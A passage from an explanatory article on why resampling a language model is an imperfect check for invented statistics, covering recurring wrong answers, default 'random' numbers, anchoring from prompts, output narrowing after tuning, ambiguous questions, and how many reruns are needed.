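Wrong whole-number answers matched much less often than wrong multiple-choice answers, partly because there are more possible wrong numbers. With three wrong options, random guesses would match a third of the time. The wrong AIME answers still matched far more often than the 0.1 percent or so expected from random guesses among 999 wrong numbers.

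In all ten comparisons, reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match each other. It also made them rarer. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off and to 25 with it on. Larger models similarly make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them.

Agreement was still a good guide to correctness on MATH-500, where it had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 with reasoning on or off.

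Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar contrast between numbers and multiple choice in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using 50 samples per question at temperature 1. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of samples for about three-quarters of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. That answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. On AIME, the errors were often spread over different numbers.

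In a smaller check with ten samples on 48 of the GPQA questions, answers with the same level of agreement were wrong 43 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

Multiple-choice results probably exaggerate how often models repeat the same wrong figure in written answers. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50 to 29 percent, so some of the agreement between its answers came from favoring certain positions in the list. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions.

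There is less evidence on the strongest models, partly because they make so few errors on standard tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the US law school admission test and found that sampling several responses had no meaningful effect on performance. The models may have repeated the same errors, but extra samples also had few errors to correct, since GPT-5 got only about 12 of 1,037 practice questions wrong.

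Models sometimes repeat a wrong number. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems, keeping the wording fixed and changing the values. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong in one problem, and a small open model from OpenAI repeatedly got a multiplication wrong when one value was 2/7. Most of the models and problems examined had failures like these, tied to particular values.

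An invented statistic may behave differently from a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, though. A model can go wrong at many points in a long calculation and end up with almost any number. When it makes up a percentage for a sentence about small firms, there is no calculation, and far fewer numbers would look plausible.

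## Why a number with nothing behind it can recur

A wrong figure can recur because the model learned it in training, because the prompt supplied it, or because the model writes a default number when nothing else determines the figure. Resampling can show the same agreement in all three cases, although only the default number has no source.

### Falsehoods and old values from training

A widely copied misprint, like the trade body's 21 percent, can recur because a model is trained to predict what people wrote. Suppose 90 percent of the pages that quote the statistic give 21 percent and the rest give the correct 12. At temperature 1, a model that had learned these proportions exactly would give 21 with probability 0.9, so two reruns would both give 21 about 81 percent of the time. The recurrence rate depends on how widely the number was copied, and the copies are not independent evidence that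 it is correct.

A model may repeat an obscure falsehood more consistently across regenerations than a famous one. The claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains often appears on pages that correct it, so a model learns the correction too, but hardly anyone writes articles correcting a statistic from a marketing brochure.

A figure that was correct when the model learned it can also be out of date by the time someone asks for it. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on stated dates, then compared the answers with each provision's history. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46.7 percent of 880 questions correctly. It gave an earlier value from the same provision 6.5 percent of the time, typically a year out of date, and some other wrong number 46.4 percent of the time.

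Outdated law therefore explains only a small part of the errors. Of the 408 other wrong numbers, 359 matched nothing in the provision's recorded history, though a few may have applied before the records begin. Nicolaysen ran each question once on this model, so the results don't show which wrong numbers would recur.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested whether disagreement between a model's answers can reveal outdated information. They asked six small open models who held certain posts or owned certain companies in years after the models' training data ended. Llama 2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, but the coach was Luis Enrique. Semantic entropy, a measure of this disagreement, distinguished facts that had changed since training from facts that had not with an average AUROC of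 0.54, barely better than guessing. When a model named someone who had left the post before the model's training data ended, the answer had lower entropy than the median correct answer in 31 percent of cases.

A score that ignored the models' answers did better, with an AUROC of 0.71 on the facts that had changed at least once before the training data ended. It estimates the probability that a fact has changed again as

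1 − exp(−ρt)

where ρ is the number of changes per year in the past and t is the number of years since the training data ended. A tax rate that usually changes every year has an 86 percent chance of having changed after two years, compared with 18 percent for a figure that changes once a decade. The test covered names rather than numbers, but a reader could make the same rough estimate for a statistic without running the prompt again.

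Old figures in one report may date from different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used 18 questions whose answers change over time, such as which city last hosted the Summer Olympics, and found that no model's answers pointed to a single year.

### Numbers that come from the prompt

If a user asks a model to explain why 40 percent of small firms have no plan for a cyberattack, most of the reports will presumably include that figure because it is in the prompt, even if the user made it up. An example meant only to show the format, such as "give each finding as a percentage (e.g. 35 percent)", could have the same effect.

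A number in the prompt can also pull the answer towards it without being copied, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) asked models to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar, and mentioned that a friend had guessed 750. Given a choice of 50, 200, 800 and 1,200, the models consistently picked 800. That is arguably sensible, since the guess was the only information they had about the jar. But the agreement between runs came entirely from the friend's guess, which may itself have been baseless.

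In the same study, the models were asked how many times the letter r occurs in "barrier" and answered 2, although the right answer is 3. When the prompt added that a friend insisted on 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered 3, even though the friend's number was also wrong.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that irrelevant numbers can shift a model's judgment. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared the score of the correct option with that of the option matching the irrelevant number. Within each model, low and high numbers seemed to affect the model's judgment through much the same internal pathways.

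Anchoring can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models count the mistakes in a passage, and the number in the prompt is also the count that earns the best score. A model could score well by moving its answer towards that number without finding the mistakes.

Resampling can't reveal any of these effects, because every run starts from the same prompt and the number in that prompt biases every answer in the same direction.

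### Default numbers

A request with no correct answer provides the clearest evidence that a number can recur with nothing behind it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for "a random integer between 1 and [N]", with N ranging from 5 to 100. Because the request gives no reason to favor any number, each should be equally likely, with a probability of 1/30, or about 0.033, when N = 30.

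Instead of drawing samples, Ansari computed the probability of each possible reply from the model's own token probabilities:

P(n) = Σᵥ [Πᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)] × P(stop | prompt and v)

Here v is a way of spelling the number n in tokens, with or without a space in front. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, then multiplies by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of 1 would include replies that begin with 1 and continue to 17. The formula then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the valid numbers add up to one.

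The distance from an even spread is

TV = ½ Σₙ |P(n) − 1/N|

which is the share of the probability that sits on the wrong numbers. If a model picking from 1 to 4 gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance would be ½ × (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45. For N = 30, the largest possible distance is 0.967, when all the probability is on one number.

Ansari compared 15 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In every pair, tuning moved the model further from an even spread. The table shows five of the pairs for N = 30 at temperature 1.

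| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after | Favorite before | Favorite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Before tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly less than if all the possible answers were equally likely. After tuning, with "Answer: " already filled in at the start of its reply, the probability was 0.9996. If the prompt were run 100 times, there would be about a 96 percent chance of getting 17 every time. The model had no fact to recall, so this contradicts the assumption that a model's samples differ when it has learned nothing about the answer.

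The favorite number differs between models, and a base model's favorite doesn't predict the tuned model's. Qwen3 1.7B favored 17 before tuning and almost never gave it afterwards. For N = 100, the most common favorite among tuned models was 42, which came first in 13 of 33 setups.

These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Ansari switched off the intermediate reasoning of the Qwen3 models. The base models also needed a different prompt format, with two worked examples, so tuning may not explain the whole difference within each pair.

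*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found similar patterns in six models across 75,600 separate calls, in seven languages and at six temperatures. Four of the models were open, and two, Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, were commercial. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in all 100 calls, even at temperature 2. Asked in Japanese, it answered 7 in only 34. For the range from 1 to 100, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave the same number in every call at the lowest temperature.

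One of the six models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out long reasoning before answering. The reasoning included ideas such as rolling dice or using the digits of π or "my birthday", and sometimes went through about 40 candidate numbers in one call. The model's answers varied somewhat more than those of most of the others, but they were still mostly the same few numbers, such as 3 for the range from 1 to 5. A figure that follows long reasoning can therefore still be a default.

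### How the default depends on the task

The tuned models in Ansari's experiment avoided round numbers. For N = 100, the base models gave the multiples of ten about as much probability as they would get if every number were equally likely, while the tuned models gave them almost none. Yet when Shaikh and colleagues had a model grade 1,000 student essays on a 100-point scale, the grades clustered on multiples of five, and the most common grade was 65. Percentages in business reports also tend to be round.

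People behave similarly. In an online survey of 200,000 people that Coronado-Blázquez describes, multiples of ten were the least popular choices for a random number from 1 to 100, but people often use round numbers when they estimate. Models may reproduce the kind of number that usually appears in each kind of text. Ansari suggests that the tuning data reflects such human habits, but couldn't test this because the models' developers had not published that data.

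Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested whether a task's instructions affect the numbers a model defaults to. They first asked five open models for random numbers and measured which ones each model favored. They then lowered the probabilities of those numbers when the models scored texts. In one version, they put the scoring instructions before the request for a random number.

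When the models scored summaries, their average correlation with human scores was 0.34 without correction, 0.35 with the general correction and 0.38 with the correction measured under the task's instructions. This task-specific correction did better than the general one for four of the five models. When the models rated chatbot replies, it did no better on average than the general one, so the evidence that defaults depend on the task is only suggestive.

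None of these experiments measured defaults for invented statistics in a report. A request for a random integer gives a model little besides its defaults to determine the number, while a sentence about small firms contains many details that could favor different numbers. Most percentages in Lucic's regenerated reports did not recur. This may mean that the models' defaults were weak, but the models also often changed the topic, which could explain the different figures. A default seems more likely to make an invented figure recur when the prompt asks for one particular figure and fixes its form, such as a score out of 100.

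### The bias towards small digits

Models also have a weaker preference that applies to digits rather than whole numbers. In many real collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. It gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is about 30 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the digits in the training text of the open OLMo 2 models closely follow this pattern. To test whether models pick it up, they assembled seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra problems whose correct answers contained each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. They adapted most of the problems from a mathematics dataset by the AI company DeepMind. Six open models all produced too many small digits. With Mistral 7B, the digit 1 often made up more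 than 12 percent of the digits, instead of 10.

In the wrong answers, the first digit that differed from the correct answer was even more likely to be small, as would happen if a model fell back on common digits when its calculation failed.

Next, they switched off the 0.01 percent of certain internal units, or neurons, that most strongly favored the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On one task, this cut the share of 1s in Mistral's answers from 21.6 to 10.7 percent. Across four models and four tasks, between 0.2 and 5 percent of all answers changed from wrong to right. But others changed from right to wrong, so overall accuracy changed only slightly, ranging from a 1.4-point drop to a 1.3-point gain. The experiment supports the view that these neurons cause some errors. It can't show that the digits in the training text created the bias, which Shao and colleagues say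 would require experiments during training.

A bias toward small digits is by itself much too weak to make a figure recur. If two runs picked their first digits independently according to Benford's law, the digits would match 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent if all nine were equally likely. Context can also override the bias. Coronado-Blázquez points out that models asked for a random number almost never answered 1, although 1 should be the usual answer if they chose numbers by how common they are in text.

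### How tuning narrows a model's answers

Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, reduces variety in more than random numbers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured how many different meanings appear in a model's output, and found that larger models were less varied than smaller ones only after post-training. Adding more post-training examples reduced variety further.

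The paper's explanation is that post-training examples cover a narrower range of meanings than the original training text. A model that fits these examples closely concentrates its probability on that range, and larger models can fit them more closely. This might help explain why larger models make fewer errors but repeat a greater share of the errors they make.

The amount of narrowing varies between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open Olmo 3 family through the stages of post-training, testing 13 models on 15 tasks. The same training method affected variety differently depending on the data used before it. A developer's choice of training examples can therefore affect how often figures recur, even if the examples add no knowledge about what the figures measure.

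Narrowing weakens the resampling check if it affects invented figures as well as learned ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that tuning raises the probability of a learned figure from 0.97 to 0.99 and of an invented one from 0.24 to 0.80. Before tuning, two reruns would both repeat the learned figure 94 percent of the time and the invented one 6 percent of the time. Afterwards, the rates would be 98 and 64 percent, so many invented figures would pass.

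### Why similar answers don't mean a precise estimate

Differences between runs show only how much the model's output varies, which can be far less than the variation in the thing it describes. If three runs give 43, 44 and 43 percent as the share of firms with no plan, a reader may mistake the small differences for a margin of error.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this gap for simulated survey respondents. They gave models the profiles of real people in the European Social Survey, including age, country, income and personal values, and had the models answer 15 questions about attitudes and well-being as those people. They could then compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer.

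GPT-5-mini answered all 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 profiles, in separate calls at temperature 1, as a test of how much its answers varied between runs. All three answers were identical in 57.9 percent of cases. The variance between runs was 0.098, on a scale where the total variance of the human answers is 1.

People with similar profiles differed far more. The profile explained 19.2 percent of the variance in the human answers, leaving 80.8 percent unexplained. The variance between runs was about 12 percent of that unexplained variance (0.098 / 0.808). The model's answers were spread about a third as widely as those of people with similar profiles, measured by standard deviation (√0.12 ≈ 0.35).

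Some of the human variation is noise, because people misread questions or answer differently on different days. If noise made up 30 percent of the total variance, removing it would leave 0.508, and the variance between runs would still be only about 19 percent of that.

The stable answers also did not closely match those of the real people. Across the main sample of 14,000 profiles, GPT-5-mini's answers correlated at only 0.26 with those of the people whose profiles it used. It answered "quite interested" for 88.6 percent of the profiles when asked about interest in politics. In the repeated test, it gave the same answer to that question all three times for 88.2 percent of profiles.

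## When changing figures are right

Resampling can also raise a false alarm, because a figure may change between runs even when one or all of its values are true. The model may state the same fact in different detail each time, or interpret the question differently. It may also have learned the fact imperfectly, made a mistake in a calculation, or estimated something that nobody has measured.

### The same fact in more or less detail

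Farquhar and colleagues describe a false alarm from their method, semantic entropy. They asked Llama 2 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one is 1998 and two are 1 October 1998. Because the year doesn't imply the day, the method put the answers in two groups and predicted a confabulation. For these three answers alone, the entropy is 0.64 nats, the same as if one answer had been 1998 and the other two 2001. Naive entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, raised no alarm.

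The day of the launch probably doesn't matter for this question, but someone who wants to know whether the launch came before or after another event in 1998 needs the full date.

Precision also affects whether an answer counts as true. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, graded the same answers with a language model acting as judge and with a stricter program called AlignScore. When the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", the judge accepted "2001" but AlignScore did not. AlignScore's verdict is defensible, since a fiscal year can begin in the previous calendar year. On AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, the judge accepted 53 percent of the answers from Qwen3 14B and AlignScore accepted 33 percent. Precision probably explains only part of that gap.

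### Several correct answers to one question

Suppose a city has 600,000 residents and its metropolitan area has 2.8 million. A model asked for "the population of the city" might give either number, and each is correct under one reading of the question. Percentage changes are ambiguous in the same way when the question doesn't specify a starting year. If a rent index was 100 in 2015 and 120 in 2020, and is 150 now, rents have risen 50 percent since 2015 and 25 percent since 2020.

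Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels in total, but only 21 before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor that relied on semantic entropy put the chance of an error at 73.8 percent because the answers varied. A second predictor, which also estimated whether the question was ambiguous, put it at 0.0 percent. However, the ambiguity estimate was only slightly higher for Pac-Man, at 0.53, than for a question with only one answer, the number of lines in a sonnet, at 0.44.

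Ambiguous questions are common. AmbigQA classified more than half of the search questions it examined as ambiguous. About 16 percent of questions are ambiguous even in TriviaQA, which many tests of resampling treat as having one right answer per question.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how much it helps to take ambiguity into account. They discarded answers one by one, starting with the most suspect, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. On their scale, discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy alone scored 0.42, and adding predicted ambiguity raised this to 0.51. Human annotators' ambiguity labels helped less than the predictions did (0.47), so some of the gain may come from something other than ambiguity.

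How much the answers vary is a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous questions from the rest barely better than chance (AUROC 0.54). A reader who sees 256 in one run and 21 in the next therefore has to consider what each number could refer to.

#### Why the runs alone can't settle it

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why variation is a good warning for some questions and a poor one for others. They compare the distribution of a model's answers, p, with the distribution of correct answers, p*:

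CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. H(p*) is the entropy of the correct answers, which is zero if only one answer is correct. The last term is the distance between the two distributions, and represents what the model has not learned.

When a question has one correct answer, the distance is −ln p(correct answer), so widely spread answers do indicate a problem. If no answer has a probability above 0.4, the correct one doesn't either, and the distance is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

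This reasoning fails when there are several correct answers. Suppose half of a model's runs give 256 and half give 21. If the correct answers are also split evenly between the two, the distance is 0. If only 256 is correct, the distance is ln 2, or 0.69. The runs are the same in both cases, so no score that uses only the runs can distinguish the two cases.

Tomov and colleagues then tested existing methods on questions with several valid answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" (heat, fuel or oxygen). The methods did little better than chance. But Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yang and colleagues that found entropy and consistency still useful for such questions. Tomov and colleagues also excluded ambiguity that a clearer question would remove, and most ambiguous statistics have that kind of ambiguity. For example, only one population figure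 for a city is right once the question specifies the city limits and the year.

According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but in ordinary use they almost always answer it without pointing out the ambiguity. A reader with two conflicting figures can therefore ask the model what each one measures, although the explanation may be invented.

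### Facts that a model gets right only some of the time

In the sotorasib example, by contrast, only one answer is right, because the drug targets the KRAS G12C mutation, not G12D. If a reader gets G12C on the first run and G12D on the second, the change makes a true answer look doubtful. A model could likewise give 1997 in one run and 1998 in another for the year a factory opened.

A recent benchmark shows how often this happens on simple tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They ran each prompt six times on 18 models. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently.

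The 86 percent comes from a strict test that groups similar prompts in fours. A model answers each prompt four times and passes the group only if all 16 answers are correct, so the score reflects changes between runs and between prompts. When the prompt stayed the same, the five models answered correctly all four times in 94 to 98 percent of cases.

The published scores can also be used to calculate how often reruns would cast doubt on a right answer. The chance that the first answer is right, minus the chance that all four are right, is the chance that the first is right and at least one of the next three is wrong. A similar subtraction gives the chance that the first answer is wrong and a later one is right.

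| Model | First answer right | All four right | First right, a later one wrong | First wrong, a later one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 16.1% | 14.9% |

Reruns rarely cast doubt on the best models' right answers, but they would cast doubt on almost a quarter of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model (16.1 / 68.7).

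When the four runs mix right and wrong answers, the first answer is right only slightly more often than not. GPT-6.2 Astra is the exception, with too few cases to say. The rate among all unstable answers must be lower, because the table leaves out prompts where the answers differed but were all wrong. Some of the "wrong" runs on Claude Opus 5.5 were refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures.

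These tasks differ greatly from recalling statistics for a report, so the rates could be quite different for a percentage or a date. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as missing a mug in a picture, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong.

### Slips in a calculation

A model can use the right method in most runs and still get a different result in others. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $200 million to $260 million, and five runs give growth of 30, 30, 23, 30 and 60 percent. The right answer is 30. In the run that gave 23, the model divided the increase by the new revenue instead of the old, and in the run that gave 60, it reported the increase in millions as a percentage.

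A model sometimes makes its mistake only when stating the final answer. Of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, 132 occurred while a model was carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the response reached the correct result step by step and then stated a different final answer. The smallest models produced 111 of the 132 failures, but larger models have made similar mistakes in the past. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) reports that o1-preview and GPT-4o, when given the same mathematics questions again, sometimes got wrong what they had previously got right.

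The usual remedy is a majority vote. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a method called self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning for one problem and keeps the most common final answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) survey such methods in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* and note that self-consistency improved accuracy on reasoning tasks with definite answers. In the revenue example, the majority answer is 30.

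How well a vote works depends on whether the wrong answers match each other. Suppose a model is right in 40 percent of runs, and someone takes five runs:

- If no two wrong answers ever match, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66 percent of the time.
- If every wrong answer is the same, the right answer has to appear at least three times, which happens only 32 percent of the time. A single run would have been more reliable.

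Random slips are closer to the first case, and a mistaken method is closer to the second. If the model usually divided by the new revenue, 23 would win the vote. Althoubi found that intermediate reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. This suggests that a vote may correct a smaller share of the remaining errors on models that reason at length, although those models also make fewer errors.

### Estimates and forecasts

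Some figures ought to vary. Nobody has counted how many cups of coffee people in a particular city drink in a day, and nobody knows next year's inflation rate. If a model gave exactly the same number every time for either, it would suggest a precision that the evidence can't support.

Averaging several estimates can reduce the error. Suppose five runs estimate the city's daily coffee consumption at 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 million cups, and the true number is 1.15 million. The estimates are off by 0.43 million on average, and the closest is off by 0.15 million. Their mean, 1.2 million, is off by only 0.05 million because the errors in the low and high estimates largely cancel out.

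Now suppose the true number is 3 million. All five estimates are too low, by 1.8 million on average. Their mean is too low by the same amount, because averaging doesn't reduce the average error when all the errors are in the same direction.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured which case is more typical. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. Because the true values range from tiny fractions to astronomical numbers, they measured errors in powers of ten. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

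error = μ + c + u

μ is the model's average error over all the questions, c is the extra error shared by all its answers to one question, and u is the remaining error in a single answer. Averaging the answers to one question can reduce only u.

The shared part c accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in a typical model's errors. The formula for the number of independent estimates that N runs are worth is

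N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is that share. With ρ = 0.906, five runs are worth 1.08 independent estimates and thirty are worth 1.10. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, compared with the 74 to 79 percent that would have been possible if the errors on each question had been centered on zero.

Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, skewing its estimates towards about a million, but this explained only a modest part of the shared error. The models ran at a fairly low temperature, 0.4, with intermediate reasoning modes off. Raising the temperature to 0.8 or 1.0 in four of the models made almost no difference. Stronger models may be less biased, but there is little reason to expect the average of five runs to be much better than a single run.

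#### Estimates of real statistics

An estimate can be useful even if no source contains the exact figure. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics that the researchers had computed from large datasets, such as the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. Few were likely to appear in training text, so the models had to work from related facts. The models gave each estimate as a probability distribution rather than a single number.

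On average, an estimate was about as accurate as a random sample of five cases, which is a low standard. If 43 percent of small firms have no cyberattack plan, a survey of five firms has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The results varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five for 74 percent of the health statistics, but only 37 percent of those on jobs and pay.

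The "43 percent of firms" in a model's report could be an estimate of this kind, with some basis in what the model has learned about businesses and security. It would then fall between a grounded figure and a fabricated one. But the report presents it as a finding, and a reader who takes it for a survey result will trust it far too much.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Renda and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how confident the models were and how accurate they were. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99 percent of the time, and the ranges contained it about 65 percent of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, gave these results:

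| Confidence requested | True answer inside the range the model stated | True answer inside a range built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The last column is encouraging for resampling because repeated runs draw on the same kind of probabilities, so the spread over many runs may be a better guide to a model's uncertainty than a range the model writes down. But Epstein and colleagues could test this on only one model, and they used only questions about the nearest power of ten. The results of Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that even a wide set of runs can miss the true value.

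Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute than resampling, but the estimates aren't independent, as resampled ones are, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked a model how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, the model gave 2 percent. Asked for five numbers with weights, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent. Across the main tests of this format, the extra estimates did not reliably improve accuracy, and asking for weights increased three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

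### Is an unstable true figure a false alarm?

If a model gives G12C on the first run and G12D on the second, Ganesh and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to doubt the first answer even if it turns out to be correct. They think a correct answer that changes with the layout of the prompt deserves as much caution as an incorrect one that does, because the same model could easily have produced the error. They attribute such a correct answer partly to luck, and give credit only to correct answers that persist when the layout changes.

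Their argument concerns changes of layout, but it is at least as strong for reruns, because a second random draw gives a model no reason to answer differently, whereas a new layout might. It also fits the reader's position. Someone who doesn't know the target of sotorasib can't tell which run happened to be right, and in the calculations from Humanity's First Exam, the first of several conflicting answers was right only about half the time.

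Discarding every figure that changes between runs throws away information. If seven runs in ten give G12C, the model has probably learned something about the drug, and taking the most common answer would recover it. The Pac-Man answers don't need a vote, because 256 and 21 are both right once the question specifies which levels to count. Even when neither method identifies the correct figure, having two candidates makes it easier to look up than having none.

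Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, turn the idea of a clearer question into a procedure. In their example, the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model several times for all the plausible answers, and combine the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model write a more specific question to which it would be the answer, such as one that names the 1967 film.
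3. Put each specific question to the model several times.
4. Keep the original answer only if it is the most common reply and its share of the replies reaches a set threshold.

On ordinary questions, this was better at recovering the valid answers a model could give than asking the model to list them. For the city, it should keep both 600,000 and 2.8 million, each with a question that specifies what the number measures.

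Both remedies can fail. A vote always produces a winner, even if every candidate is invented. If five runs give 43, 38, 61, 43 and 29 percent, the vote picks 43 only because two runs happened to give the same figure. If the model gives the wrong mutation, G12D, in six runs out of ten, the vote will usually pick it. Tang and colleagues' procedure tests whether the model returns to an answer, so a misprint that the model has learned, or a default number, could also pass.

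The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ganesh and colleagues want to know how far to trust a model on a certain kind of question, and for that purpose a lucky answer shouldn't count as a success. A reader with one report wants to know whether a particular figure is true, which doesn't depend on what another run might have produced. Neither position justifies quoting the figure unchecked. But when the figure matters, the reply gives the better practical advice, which is to ask a more specific question, since that takes little effort. Suppose the reader asks what share of British firms with fewer than 50 employees had no cyberattack plan in 2024. If the answers still range from 38 to 61 percent, none of them is worth keeping. If they agree on one number, the reader has a precise claim to look up.

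## How many samples are needed and what a result is worth

Repeated answers to one specific question are easy to compare, but the reader still has to decide how many to collect and how much agreement to require. If a single run gives a particular figure with probability p, two further runs will both repeat it with probability p². If the model gives the figure 90 percent of the time, both reruns will match it 81 percent of the time, so a reader who requires two matches will flag it 19 percent of the time. A figure that the model gives 30 percent of the time will pass 9 percent of the time.

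In a long report, several figures will be flagged even if the model reproduces them consistently. If a report has 20 figures with p = 0.9 and the reader checks each one separately, about four will fail on average, and all 20 will pass only 1.5 percent of the time.

Adding reruns makes this worse if every one must still match, and helps only if the rule allows a few mismatches. The table shows how often a figure passes under five rules.

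| Rule | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 reruns match | 81% | 36% | 9% |
| At least 1 of 2 matches | 99% | 84% | 51% |
| At least 4 of 5 match | 92% | 34% | 3% |
| All 10 match | 35% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| At least 7 of 10 match | 99% | 38% | 1% |

At both ends of the table, five reruns with one mismatch allowed work better than two reruns that must both match. Ten reruns separate the stable figures from the unstable ones almost perfectly. A figure with p = 0.6 remains hard to classify because it is neither very stable nor very unstable.

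### What a run of matches rules out

Suppose the model disagrees with the figure in a share d of runs. The chance that n reruns all match is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on d is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no disagreement in 3 reruns, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 63 percent, so three matches are compatible with a model that gives some other number more than half the time. The bound falls to 26 percent for 10 matching reruns and 14 percent for 20, and it takes 59 to get below 5 percent. The original output doesn't count as one of the reruns, because it determined which figure the reader was looking for.

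When some of the reruns disagree, the reader can estimate the recurrence rate from the share that match. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, worked out how many samples a similar estimate needs. They wanted to know how often a model answers a given question correctly, which they call its expected accuracy, μ. With k samples, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

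1.96 × √(μ(1 − μ) / k)

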